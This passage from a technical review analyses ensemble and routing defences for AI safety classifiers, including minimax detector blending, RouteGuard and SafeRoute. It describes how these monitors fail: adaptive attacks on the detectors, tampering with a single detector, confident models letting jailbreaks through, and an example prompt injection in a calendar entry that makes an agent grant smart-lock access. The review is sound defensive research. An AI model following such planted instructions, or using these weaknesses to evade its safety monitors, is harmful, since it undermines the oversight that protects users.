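The minimax blend depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so a single detector can have a large effect. Suppose the input in the example is harmless and the 0.90 is a false alarm. If 99 detectors gave 0.02 and one gave 0.90, the average would be 0.029, but the minimax blend would still be 0.436. A detector that tends to flag some harmless type of input, as PIGuard does with ASCII art, would move the blended score for every such input towards the middle of the scale, however many other detectors gave it a low score.

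The same thing happens when most of the outputs are high. If they are 0.02, 0.90 and 0.90, the average rises to 0.61, but the minimax blend stays at 0.436. One detector that confidently misses an attack can therefore offset any number of detectors that catch it.

At an alarm threshold of 0.5, this apparently soft aggregation is equivalent to hard selection by confidence, because the blend always gives the same verdict as the most confident detector. The formula gives a score above 0.5 exactly when a + b is greater than 1, which means that the highest output is further from 0.5 than the lowest. An overconfident detector would therefore decide far more cases than it should, and a defender without data can't check the detectors' calibration.

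With a lower threshold, one confident detector could raise the alarm alone. At 0.4, for example, the defence would flag an input with outputs of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.90. Whether this is wise depends on how often harmless inputs produce similar disagreements, and the defender lacks the data to find out. Experiments can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, but an operator has to choose one to use the defence.

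### Four small detectors against NSS

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house numbers cut from street photographs. The four detectors were shallow networks whose only input was the classifier's raw scores for the ten classes. Blending the detectors required no training data, but Granese and colleagues had to train each detector on attacks with a different objective: cross-entropy, Gini impurity and two measures of how far the classifier's predictions move. All the training attacks used PGD, which changes an image in many small steps, with a limit on how much any one pixel can change (an L-infinity limit).

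The next table compares the blend with NSS, the strongest single detector from the 2022 study. All figures are AUROCs, and a detector again had to catch every successful version of an image.

| Attacks at once | Limit on the change | CIFAR-10: NSS | CIFAR-10: blend | SVHN: NSS | SVHN: blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 in total over all pixels | 0.540 | 0.568 | 0.369 | 0.730 |
| 4 | 40 in total over all pixels | 0.761 | 0.921 | 0.431 | 0.927 |
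| 12 | 0.03125 for any pixel | 0.830 | 0.823 | 0.863 | 0.814 |
| 12 | 0.0625 for any pixel | 0.960 | 0.920 | 0.889 | 0.891 |
| 13 | 0.125 for any pixel | 0.094 | 0.889 | 0.329 | 0.892 |
| 12 | 0.25 for any pixel | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.516 | 0.923 |
| 12 | 0.5 for any pixel | 0.825 | 0.946 | 0.467 | 0.929 |

The blend is usually better, often by a wide margin, but NSS is slightly ahead on CIFAR-10 when the limit on the change to each pixel is small, and also at 0.25. Granese and colleagues say NSS does well on small changes because it examines the image itself and was trained on similar attacks.

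The largest gap on CIFAR-10, 0.889 against 0.094, comes from a single weakness in NSS. The gap occurs in the only group that includes Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. Against Square Attack alone, NSS also had an AUROC of 0.094, so it consistently rated the attacked images as more natural than real ones. Against each of the other 12 attacks in the group, its AUROC was at least 0.99. The test is meant to expose such weaknesses, but a gap of 0.8 is a poor measure of how much better the blend is on most attacks.

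Even some of the good results would be hard to use in practice. With a total change of 40 on CIFAR-10, a blend set to catch 95% of the attacked images in every version would also flag 26.4% of harmless images, and NSS would flag 67.3%. At a limit of 0.25 per pixel, the blend would flag 8.8% and NSS only 0.6%.

Granese and colleagues also tested the setting their theory assumes, in which every attack has a detector trained to catch it. On CIFAR-10, with all four objectives and the smallest limit per pixel, the blend had an AUROC of 0.956 and NSS had 0.873. For the four largest limits, the blend had between 0.963 and 0.968, while NSS had 0.996. These results confirm that a minimax blend of weak detectors can be worse than one good detector. They are consistent with the theory, because NSS was not in the blend.

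The paper leaves out the most important comparison, which is between the blend and a plain average or maximum of the same four detectors. It is therefore unclear whether the minimax weights helped or whether any combination would have done as well. The midpoint between the highest and lowest outputs would be another useful baseline. The formula always gives each extreme a weight between about 0.37 and 0.63, so the midpoint is never far from the minimax score. At a threshold of 0.5, the two rules classify every input the same way.

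### Adding a fifth detector

A new detector can join the blend without retraining anything. In their 2023 version, Granese and colleagues added NSS to the four shallow detectors. For CIFAR-10 attacks limited to a change of 0.03125 per pixel, this raised the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.899, compared with 0.830 for NSS alone. Adding feature squeezing instead raised the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.768 for attacks with a total change of 10. These gains are plausible because both detectors use different information from the other four. However, the 2023 paper reports the additions only for attacks on which the original blend had done worse than the added detector.

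In the 2024 paper's wider tests, adding a fifth detector sometimes made the blend worse. On SVHN, against four PGD attacks with a limit of 0.0625 per pixel, adding NSS lowered the AUROC from 0.946 to 0.874. NSS alone had 0.912, so the combination did worse than either NSS or the original four-detector blend. The formula suggests this happens because any new detector can have the highest or lowest output on some inputs, and the others can't override it. An operator with no data couldn't know in advance whether adding a detector would help.

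### A bound for attacks that no detector has seen

The theory assumes that at least one detector works against each attack. For a new attack that breaks this assumption, Granese and colleagues adapt a general result about changes in data:

error with the new attack ≤ error with the old attacks + d + label disagreement

The label disagreement is zero if the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The term d measures how different the old and new attacked inputs are:

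d = 2 × the largest value of |P_old(B) − P_new(B)| over all sets of inputs B

P_old(B) is the probability that an old attack produces an input in B, and P_new(B) is the corresponding probability for the new attack. If the two attacks produce each input with the same probability, d is zero and the error can't rise.

The bound is too loose to reassure an operator, because d can reach 2 while an error rate can't exceed 1. Suppose the new attack always leaves a faint pattern in one corner of the image, and the old attacks never do. If B is the set of images with that pattern, then d = 2. With an old error of 5%, the bound on the new error is 205%, even if the detectors catch every new attack.

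The bound could be tightened by dropping the factor of 2, which the proof does not need, and multiplying d by the share of inputs that are attacks, since harmless inputs stay the same. If half of the inputs are attacks, the limit in this example falls to 55%. But that only allows for the possibility that the detectors miss every new attack, which could happen with any defence. The bound would apply equally to a single detector or a plain average, because it does not depend on the minimax weights. A defender with no examples of the new attack also can't estimate d.

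The experiments are more informative, because all four detectors were trained only on PGD but tested against other attacks too. On CIFAR-10, the blend had an AUROC of 0.861 against HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the classifier's answers, and 0.827 against small rotations and shifts. Against one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that will fool the classifier, its AUROC was 0.534, barely better than chance. Against an adapted version of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, it ranged from 0.571 to 0.786. The blend can therefore work against unfamiliar attacks, but how well it does against one is a poor guide to how well it will do against another.

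### Attacks aimed at the detectors

In most of these tests, the attacker tried to fool only the classifier. An appendix covers adaptive attacks, which also try to fool the detectors. The blend did much worse against these attacks, and in many tests its AUROC fell below 0.5. Targeting all the detectors together usually did more damage than targeting them one at a time.

Granese and colleagues then trained stronger versions of the four detectors on adaptive attacks and repeated one of the hardest tests. The best single detector had an AUROC of 0.362 and the blend had 0.546, which is clearly better but still close to chance. They argue that an adaptive attack on many detectors takes a lot of resources, and that the defender can always add another detector, but they leave the question of how many resources to future work.

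The 2023 paper also describes the risk that someone might tamper with a detector before the defender receives it. This is especially serious with the minimax formula because if one detector outputs 0 for a chosen kind of attack, the blended score can't rise above 0.5, even if every other detector assigns probability 1 to an attack.

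## Sending each conversation to specialist safety models

RouteGuard, which Mo and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses a language model to read each conversation and choose the specialist safety models that should check it. It chooses them by topic, whereas *SafeRoute*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues, chooses by difficulty. The minimax blend of Granese and colleagues uses only the detectors' outputs, not the topic of the input.

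There are five specialists, each a language model with 0.6 billion parameters:

- agent safety: unsafe actions by AI agents
- cybersecurity: cyberattacks, copyright violations and leaks of sensitive information
- physical harm: violence, weapons and drugs, self-harm, mental health crises, and abuse of children or animals
- non-violent misconduct: unethical behaviour without violence
- social risks: hate speech, sexual content, misinformation and political controversy

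These lists cover 14 of the 15 categories that Mo and colleagues use. Terrorism and organised crime is missing, probably because of a mistake in the description. If no specialist could report that category, RouteGuard would score zero on it.

The selector outputs a set of specialist names, such as {agent, cyber}. Each named specialist lists the violations it finds in its own domain, and the final verdict is the union of those lists. If the set is empty, RouteGuard treats the conversation as safe and runs no specialists.

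In one example, a user asks an AI agent for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. Human annotators labelled this as an agent-safety violation, a cyberattack and non-violent misconduct, so the selector should call three specialists. If the selector left out the cybersecurity specialist, RouteGuard could still flag the conversation but would miss the cyberattack label.

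This design falls between choosing one specialist and blending them all. Several specialists may check the same input, but RouteGuard does not weight their findings. If any selected specialist finds a problem, the verdict is unsafe. Specialists that the selector leaves out have no influence.

### When the selector calls nobody

Selecting no specialists saves computation and keeps false alarms down. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. When the safeguards ran one at a time, each had a refusal rate between 8% and 39%, and 60% of the prompts were refused under at least one. When all seven ran together, the rate was 83%, partly because two of them change how the model generates its answer. RouteGuard's specialists only classify, so the 60% is the closer comparison.

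RouteGuard labels a conversation unsafe only if the selector calls a specialist and that specialist flags it. Suppose the selector calls at least one specialist for 95% of unsafe conversations and 10% of harmless ones, and the specialists flag 95% of the unsafe conversations they receive and 10% of the harmless ones. RouteGuard would then catch 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of unsafe conversations and raise false alarms on only 1% of harmless ones. The any-detector rule instead raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

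Calling an unnecessary specialist usually does no harm, because Mo and colleagues trained each one to return an empty list both for harmless conversations and for violations outside its domain. Missing the right specialist is much more serious. If the selector wrongly chooses no specialists, the mistake is final because no later step looks at the conversation again. Sending a cyberattack only to the social-risk specialist is nearly as bad, because that specialist has learned to ignore cyberattacks.

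An operator would therefore want the selector to call too many specialists rather than too few. RouteGuard's selector produces text and has no obvious threshold to adjust, but an operator could check the probability it assigns to the empty set, and accept that answer only when the probability is very high.

### A small lead on familiar sources

Mo and colleagues trained and tested RouteGuard on GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations they assembled from nine existing safety datasets. Annotators relabelled every conversation under the same 15 categories. About half of the conversations (16,423) are unsafe, and 35.17% of those contain more than one kind of violation, which is why the selector can choose several specialist models for one conversation.

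Mo and colleagues test on new conversations from the datasets that supplied the training examples, and separately on datasets they held out entirely.

The main measure is macro category F1, the plain mean of the F1 scores for all 15 categories. F1 falls with both missed cases and wrong labels. Rare categories count as much as common ones, so child abuse, with 70 single-violation conversations in GuardZoo, has the same weight as hate speech, with 2,259.

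On familiar sources, RouteGuard scored 70.99, and the best single model, which Mo and colleagues fine-tuned on all the categories, scored 70.54. A handful of conversations could account for this 0.45-point difference. Suppose the test contains 20 cases of child abuse, and a model finds 14 of them and wrongly applies the label five times. Its F1 for the category is 71.8. Finding two more cases would raise that F1 to 78.0 and add 0.42 to the macro average. In a separate experiment, RouteGuard with a four-billion-parameter selector scored 70.24, slightly below the best single model.

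The category scores cover only unsafe conversations, so they don't reflect false alarms on harmless ones. Mo and colleagues call single models a strong baseline for the simpler question of whether a conversation is safe, and say RouteGuard's main advantage is in naming the type of violation.

The selector's quality mattered far more. Mo and colleagues also tried four simpler selectors with the same specialists. One copies the domains of a conversation's nearest neighbours, the most similar conversations in the training data. Another is a small network that reads a fixed embedding of the text. The other two learn to match conversations to domains, either by placing related ones close together or by predicting links in a graph. With these selectors, macro F1 was between 48.55 and 58.96. An operator who had only these selectors would have done better to use one model for everything.

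### Less than half the score on new sources

On the held-out sources, RouteGuard's macro F1 was 31.01 and the best single model's was 28.93. Every system tested lost more than half of the score it had on familiar sources. RouteGuard's lead grew to about two points, which is some evidence that dividing the work helps with unfamiliar text, but that lead is small compared with the 40 points RouteGuard lost.

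Some of the fall may come from how the score is calculated. The formula always divides by 15, so if the held-out datasets have no examples of some categories and those categories count as zero, the macro average drops however well the models perform. This can't be the whole explanation, because micro F1, which pools the labels from all categories, also fell sharply.

The nearest-neighbour selector had an F1 of only 29.47 on the basic task of recognising unsafe conversations. Flagging every conversation would have scored about 67 if half of them were unsafe, as in GuardZoo overall. On the same assumption, the system caught between 17% of the unsafe conversations, if it raised no false alarms, and 35%, if it flagged every harmless one. This was probably because unsafe conversations in an unfamiliar style had harmless ones as their nearest neighbours, so the selector returned the empty set.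 RouteGuard used the same specialists and did better on every measure.

Mo and colleagues say that this test covers only a change of data source, not new languages, other media such as images, or fast-emerging types of threat. They also do not claim that their five domains are the best way to divide the categories.

### Specialists against interchangeable experts

Mo and colleagues tested whether the specialists need to differ from each other by replacing them with five models of the same size, each trained on all the categories. These models differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. For each training conversation, Mo and colleagues tried every subset of a given size and trained the selector to pick the one whose combined labels were closest to the annotators'.

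The interchangeable experts did slightly better than RouteGuard on macro F1 when a small selector (0.6 billion parameters) chose two at a time. RouteGuard did better with a four-billion-parameter selector, which improved the interchangeable experts' results only a little. Mo and colleagues conclude that a better selector helps only when the experts differ enough for the choice between them to matter.

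This is plausible, and it has a simple counterpart for voting. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models a set of equally accurate models whose mistakes depend on correlated hidden variables. As the number of models grows, the error of a majority vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where α is the accuracy of each model, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time, the vote's error approaches about 5% at a correlation of 0.25 and 19% at 0.9. At a correlation of 1 it is 20%, the same as for one model. A selector has nothing to work with in that last case either, because every expert makes the same mistakes.

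However, the experiment changed the selector's task as well as the experts. RouteGuard's selector learns to name the topic of a conversation, which it can read from the text. The other selector learns which of several near-copies happened to do best, which may be mostly chance. RouteGuard's selector can also return the empty set, so a larger one can improve the verdict by better judging what is safe. A selector that must always call two experts can't improve the verdict in this way.

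A direct comparison of the specialists with single models is more informative. The table gives macro F1 within each domain.

| Domain | Categories | Specialist, 0.6B | Single model, 0.6B | Single model, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 1 | 94.37 | 80.64 | 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 3 | 83.68 | 80.62 | 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 5 | 78.63 | 73.12 | 78.34 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 1 | 81.53 | 82.58 | 82.80 |
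| Social risks | 4 | 70.66 | 68.94 | 74.23 |

The specialists beat the single model of the same size in four of the five domains. Averaged over the 14 categories, they score 78.8, against 74.7 for that model and 78.5 for the one with eight billion parameters. Five small specialists therefore roughly match a single model more than twice their combined size. Much of this result comes from the agent safety category. Without it, the eight-billion-parameter model leads slightly, 78.1 to 77.6.

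This comparison and the main test probably measure different things, so the gap between the specialists' 78.8 and RouteGuard's 70.99 is not a reliable measure of how much the selector's mistakes lower the score. The large single model has no selector, and its gap is just as wide (78.5 in this comparison and at most 70.54 in the main test).

The comparison with the best single model also doesn't show how much specialisation helps. RouteGuard's selectors have four or eight billion parameters and are fine-tuned from the same family of safety models as the single-model baselines, and RouteGuard then runs up to five more models. Its small lead could come from dividing the work, from the extra computation, or from using a large safety model as the selector. A fairer test would hold the total computation fixed. Another useful test would use the correct domains for each conversation in place of the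 selector's choices, to measure how much the selector's mistakes reduce performance.

### Separating the selector's errors from the experts'

*Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing* (Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi, 2026) reports a test of this kind on text from seven safety datasets. The test measured how well a language model predicts the text, not whether it detects attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence about RouteGuard. Each expert was a small set of extra weights added to the same base model. The figures below are reductions in log loss compared with one expert trained on all the data.

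| Experts | How Lovett and colleagues chose one for each prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One per dataset | nearest dataset centre | 0.038 |
| One per dataset | trained classifier | 0.064 |
| One per dataset | true dataset label | 0.086 |
| One per dataset | best expert in hindsight | 0.093 |
| Overlapping | largest share | 0.118 |
| Overlapping | best expert in hindsight | 0.143 |

With one expert per dataset, replacing the trained classifier with the true label improved the gain by 0.022. In the overlapping design, every expert trains on every prompt, with a weight that depends on how close the prompt is to the expert's position in a map of the data. These experts did better than the separate ones even when the true labels were used to route prompts to the separate ones, although some of this advantage may come from using about seven times as much training computation. Lovett and colleagues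 found that the separate experts were weakest on datasets whose content overlapped with others. RouteGuard's specialists are also strictly separate, although more than a third of GuardZoo's unsafe conversations have several violations.

The same study supports the view that experts should not be interchangeable. A blend of seven overlapping specialists gained 0.1095, while a blend of four copies trained with different seeds gained 0.0305. The larger number of specialists probably doesn't explain the difference. Each extra copy added less than the one before (0.0164, 0.0090 and 0.0051 for the second, third and fourth), so further copies would be unlikely to add much.

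A bad choice also does more harm when the experts are specialists. Blending the seven with equal weights still gained 0.0661, so the selector's weights accounted for the other 0.0434. When Lovett and colleagues shuffled which expert received which weight, the blend became 0.0671 worse than the single expert trained on everything. Picking one specialist at random was 0.4144 worse. If a selector can't recognise the topic, blending these experts equally would work much better than picking one.

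### Adding a specialist for a new threat

An operator can add a specialist without retraining the others, which is a practical argument for using them. Mo and colleagues tested this by introducing the five domains one at a time: agent safety, physical harm, social risks, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct. For each domain, they trained a new specialist, left the existing ones unchanged, and updated the selector using 20% of the data from all the domains. They also fine-tuned single models of three sizes on each new domain in turn. RouteGuard kept its performance better than the single models, which became worse at naming categories.

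The comparison puts the single models at a disadvantage because RouteGuard's selector had old examples to learn from and they did not. Networks often lose old skills when they train only on new material, and mixing in old examples is a standard remedy. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model memorised facts from six tasks in sequence. After five later updates, it retained 84.8% of its recall on the first task if half of each update's training material came from earlier tasks, and 19.3% otherwise. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also finds that replaying old training data greatly reduces forgetting. A single model given the same 20% as the selector might have closed much of the gap. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on having this data.

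It also depends on having enough examples of the new threat. Until the operator updates the selector, it can send conversations involving that threat only to the existing specialists or to none. Those specialists may not handle them well, since nobody trained them to flag the new violation or to leave it to another model.

Selectors for general-purpose language models can add new models with less old data. *Federate the Router* (2026) adds three models to its selector after testing them on 10% of each participant's prompts, and keeps all the parts for existing models frozen. *FlexOlmo* (2025) goes further by learning a separate selector entry for each expert, using only that expert's data and a shared public model. An expert can then be added or removed by adding or removing its entry. Because the entries are not trained against each other, *FlexOlmo* includes a correction that makes each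 new expert a little harder to select.

Modularity also makes repairs easier. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) replaced a coding expert with a better-trained version and raised coding scores by 16.5 points, while scores in other domains hardly changed. Lovett and colleagues found that 94% of the harmful requests in one benchmark went to the same expert. Retraining only that expert on safe responses cut the attack success rate from 0.51 to 0.02, and the same training data had no effect when they used it on a different expert. (Much of the original harm came from their own training data, which included unsafe responses. The base model's rate was only about 0.05.)

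Adding specialists makes the selector's task harder. When Lovett and colleagues increased the number of experts from six to fifteen, the gain from always using the best expert in hindsight rose from 0.143 to 0.160. But the selector's first choice was the best expert for only 58% of prompts, down from 95%, and the gain from picking one expert at random in proportion to its share fell from 0.126 to 0.100.

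*LiSA* (2026) avoids this by leaving a single safety model unchanged and adding a memory of written policies derived from mistakes that users report. When no policy applies, the safety model's decision stands. This method needs far fewer examples than training a specialist, so it may work better in the first weeks of a new threat.

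## Deciding when a small safety model needs a larger one

Unlike RouteGuard, SafeRoute has only two experts, a small safety model and a large one. Both classify conversations as harmful or not, and a selector predicts when the large model is needed. Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-1B (one billion parameters) as the small model and usually Llama-Guard-3-8B (eight billion) as the large one.

The large model is only slightly better overall. On the test set of WildGuardMix, a public dataset of prompts and responses with harm labels, the small model had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. But they make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues calculated the F1 of an oracle that knows the correct answers and uses the large model only when the large model is right and the small one is wrong. It reached 0.810 and used the large model for 5.09% of the inputs (86 of 1,689).

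The oracle beats the large model because it keeps the small model's verdict when the large one would be wrong. The three F1 scores imply that the large model gets roughly 40 to 100 inputs wrong that the small one gets right. A needless escalation can therefore replace a correct verdict with a wrong one, as well as wasting computation.

A score computed by picking the correct model in hindsight can also be higher than any real selector could achieve. If two models guess independently at random, and each is right half the time, at least one is right 75% of the time. An oracle that always picked a correct guess when there was one would score 75%, but no real selector could beat 50%, because nothing in the input shows which guess will be right.

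### Labels, features and rare cases

To train the selector, Lee and colleagues ran both models on the training part of WildGuardMix and gave each input a label t:

t = 1 if the large model is right and the small one is wrong

t = 0 otherwise

In one example with t = 1, a user asks how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small model flags the exchange as harmful, and the large one correctly accepts it. Hard cases therefore include false alarms as well as missed harm. The F1 scores imply that at least a quarter of the 86 hard cases were false alarms.

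The selector takes as input the small model's final-layer representation of the last token. The small model already uses this representation for its own verdict, so obtaining it takes almost no extra compute. A three-layer network turns it into a score f between 0 and 1, and training minimises the log loss of f as a prediction of t.

If f is above a threshold, the large model runs and its verdict replaces the small one's, which makes this hard selection. Both models have already run on escalated inputs, so averaging their verdicts would take no extra runs, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

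Hard cases are so rare that a selector could be right about 95% of the time by never escalating. Lee and colleagues had another language model write seven paraphrases of every training example, and labelled these by the same rule. They also filled each training batch with roughly equal numbers of hard and easy cases, which inflates the selector's score, f. If 5.09% of real inputs are hard, a selector calibrated on balanced batches gives 0.5 to inputs with about a 5% chance of being hard, and 0.95 to inputs with about a 50% chance. So an operator setting the threshold can't read f as the probability that an input is hard.

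The label also leaves something out. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that the best rule escalates when

P(large model right) − P(small model right) > cost of escalating

Suppose that on one type of input, the large model alone is right 30% of the time and the small model alone is right another 30%. Escalating these inputs gains nothing on average. On a second type, the large model alone is right 20% of the time and the small model alone is never right. A selector trained on SafeRoute's label would favour escalating the first type, although only the second benefits. Jitkrittum and colleagues also trained selectors with a label of −1 for inputs that only the small model gets right, which avoids this problem.

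### Why entropy misses confident mistakes

A simpler rule is to escalate whenever the small model is undecided. Lee and colleagues computed the entropy of its probabilities for "safe" and "harmful" and escalated when the entropy was above 0.5 bits, which happens when the probability of harm is between about 0.11 and 0.89. If the small model gives a jailbreak a 2% chance of being harmful, the entropy is 0.14 bits, so the jailbreak isn't escalated and gets through.

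Safety models often report high confidence that doesn't match their accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* that most of Llama-Guard3's predictions on WildGuardMix prompts had a confidence of at least 90%, although confidence and accuracy differed by 20.5 percentage points on average. The entropy rule would accept all of those high-confidence predictions. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a 0.6-billion-parameter model reported a confidence of 1.0 but failed nearly half the time, so no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

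A safety model's verdict depends on one weighted combination of the numbers in its final representation, so inputs with the same verdict and confidence can have very different representations. In a simplified example with two numbers, the first determines the verdict and the second rises with persuasive language. Inputs represented as (−4, 0) and (−4, 3) both get a 1.8% probability of harm and an entropy of 0.13 bits. If the small model is usually wrong about inputs like the second, a selector that uses these hidden features can learn to escalate them, but an entropy rule can't tell the two apart.

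Two of Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Among jailbreaks from the HarmBench test set, both SafeRoute and the oracle escalated a persuasion-based jailbreak more often than any other. The selector also overfitted badly when it read features from ModernBERT, a separate text encoder, instead of from the small model. The useful information therefore seems to be in how the small model processes a text, as well as in the text itself.

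Hidden features can't help if the small model doesn't represent the relevant information. If it can't decode a cipher, for example, the selector may be unable to distinguish a harmful message from a harmless one. The features also contain no direct information about the large model. Lee and colleagues tried adding the large model's representation, which improved accuracy but made the system slower than using the large model alone.

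### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

The table gives the F1 for identifying hard cases, not for detecting harm. The selector trained only on WildGuardMix, so the last four datasets were new to it. Granite is Granite-Guardian-3-8B, a second large model that Lee and colleagues tried.

| Dataset | Entropy | Entropy, temperature-scaled | SafeRoute | Entropy (Granite) | SafeRoute (Granite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
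| WildGuardMix | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| ToxicChat | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| XSTest | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| HarmBench | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

SafeRoute is clearly better than plain entropy on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, OpenAI Moderation, entropy is better with both large models. SafeRoute's average lead is about half as large on new data. With Llama-Guard-3-8B, it falls from 0.22 on the two WildGuardMix tests to 0.11 on the other four datasets, and with Granite it falls from 0.25 to 0.12.

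The low scores for temperature scaling are misleading. This method recalibrates a model by dividing its logits (raw scores) by a constant. Hu's *Safety-Flag* reports that it reduced calibration error in six language models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing which predictions were most confident. Plain and temperature-scaled entropy would therefore escalate the same inputs if an operator set both to escalate the same share.

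Plain entropy and temperature scaling differ in the table because Lee and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 bits for both. Scaling lowers an overconfident model's confidence, so many more inputs cross that threshold. Escalating every input on WildGuardMix would give an F1 of 0.097, barely below the 0.105 for temperature scaling. If the scaled rule missed no hard cases, it escalated 92% of the inputs. Plain entropy might also have done better with another threshold. A fairer test would have every method escalate the same share of inputs.

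Lee and colleagues found that SafeRoute's overall harm detection was comparable to the large model's when the large model was Llama-Guard-3-8B, and that SafeRoute added less delay than the entropy rules. With Granite as the large model, SafeRoute was faster than the entropy rules on OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench, but some of those rules improved harm detection slightly more.

Other cascades have done well using confidence alone. *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports that one such cascade, with models of two and eight billion parameters, came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy at 55% lower cost. Calibration also affects cost by changing how many inputs go to the larger model. In *UniGuard* (2026), a calibrated safety model handled about three-quarters of the test inputs itself, while an uncalibrated version handled only about two-fifths.

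Google DeepMind's system, described by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, uses a small classifier trained on Gemini's hidden states to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It accepts the classifier's verdict when the score is very high or very low, and otherwise asks a full language model. Sending about 8% of inputs to the larger model gave a lower error rate than using either model alone, though the error bars were wide. Beyond a certain point, sending more inputs raised the error rate, as one would expect if the larger model sometimes overturns correct verdicts.

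### What each escalation costs

Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse their system can be than the oracle:

expected loss ≤ oracle's expected loss + M√e

Here e is the share of inputs on which the selector's choice differs from the label, and M is the typical gap between the two models' losses. The bound weights a missed hard case and a needless escalation equally, so it is a poor guide for an operator. On WildGuardMix, e is 5.09% for a selector that never escalates. With SafeRoute's F1 of 0.54, e would be 4.6% if precision and recall were equal, and 6.8% if the selector caught 80% of the hard cases. Judged by the bound, never escalating would therefore look better than using the selector that catches 80% of them.

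An example with 1,000 inputs shows the trade-off. At the oracle's rate of 5.09%, about 51 of them are hard. Suppose the large model takes eight times as much compute to run as the small one, in line with their sizes. Both selectors in the table have an F1 of 0.54, but the cautious one has a lower threshold.

| System | Inputs sent to the large model | Hard cases caught | Cost, in runs of the small model |
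|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Balanced selector | 51 | 28 | 1,408 |
| Cautious selector | 99 | 41 | 1,792 |
| Large model only | 1,000 | 51 | 8,000 |

The cautious selector catches 13 more hard cases and uses 384 more units of computation, or about 30 per extra case. It also makes about 35 more needless escalations. At the average rate that the WildGuardMix scores imply, one or two of these would turn a correct verdict into a wrong one. Its lower threshold is still a good choice if avoiding a safety error is worth more than about 35 runs of the small model, which it almost certainly is.

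*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's cascade for detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier uses about one-third as much compute as the second and sends it roughly 10% of traffic. The first stage therefore accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.1 × 3), or 77%, of the total compute. Halving the share of traffic that reaches the second stage would save only about 12%, so there is little reason to escalate less. The cascade escalates exchanges that look suspicious rather than those the first classifier is unsure about, so the second classifier never sees an exchange that the first confidently judges harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own earlier tests.

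With a calibrated small model, the threshold follows directly from the costs. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) shows that the best rule accepts the small model's answer when its confidence is at least

1 − (large model's error rate + cost penalty)

If the large model is wrong 10% of the time and the penalty for running it equals a 2% error rate, the threshold is 0.88. This assumes the large model is equally reliable on all inputs, whereas SafeRoute tries to learn which inputs the large model handles better.

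### DynaRoute's score on a balanced test

DynaRoute applies SafeRoute's design to DynaGuard, a family of safety models, with 1.7 billion parameters in the small model and eight billion in the large one. The selector reads 2,048 hidden features from the small model. StevenMup2004, in *DynaRoute Router Model (DynaGuard 1.7B / 8B)*, handles rare hard cases with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the selector already classifies well. In its usual form, the loss for a hard case is

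−0.75 (1 − f)² ln f

The factor (1 − f)² is 0.01 at f = 0.9 and 0.49 at f = 0.3, so training concentrates on the hard cases that the selector still misses.

DynaRoute's F1 of 0.75 is much higher than SafeRoute's, but it was measured on a balanced test. If half of the test inputs were hard, the published precision and recall imply that the selector caught 76% of the hard cases and needlessly escalated 26% of the others. At SafeRoute's rate of 5.09% hard cases, the same selector would escalate about 29% of all inputs, and its F1 would fall to 0.23. The figures are also consistent with a test of only 100 examples. The model card gives no result for an entropy rule, so we can't tell from it whether hidden features helped.

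### When more judges don't help

Instead of choosing between models, a system can run several and blend their verdicts. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, did this with five general-purpose language models. Their test had 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public service chatbots and 159 attacks that another language model had written and refined. Each model gave a verdict and a confidence level, which they converted to a score from 0 to 1. They chose fixed weights and an alarm threshold using four-fifths of the prompts and tested on the rest, rotating through five splits.

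| Number of judges | Best F1 | Combinations that beat their best smaller part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | n/a |
| 2 | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

The best blend made only about seven fewer mistakes on the 929 prompts than GPT-5.1, the best single judge. Even that gain may be overstated, because Le and colleagues chose the best combinations by their test scores.

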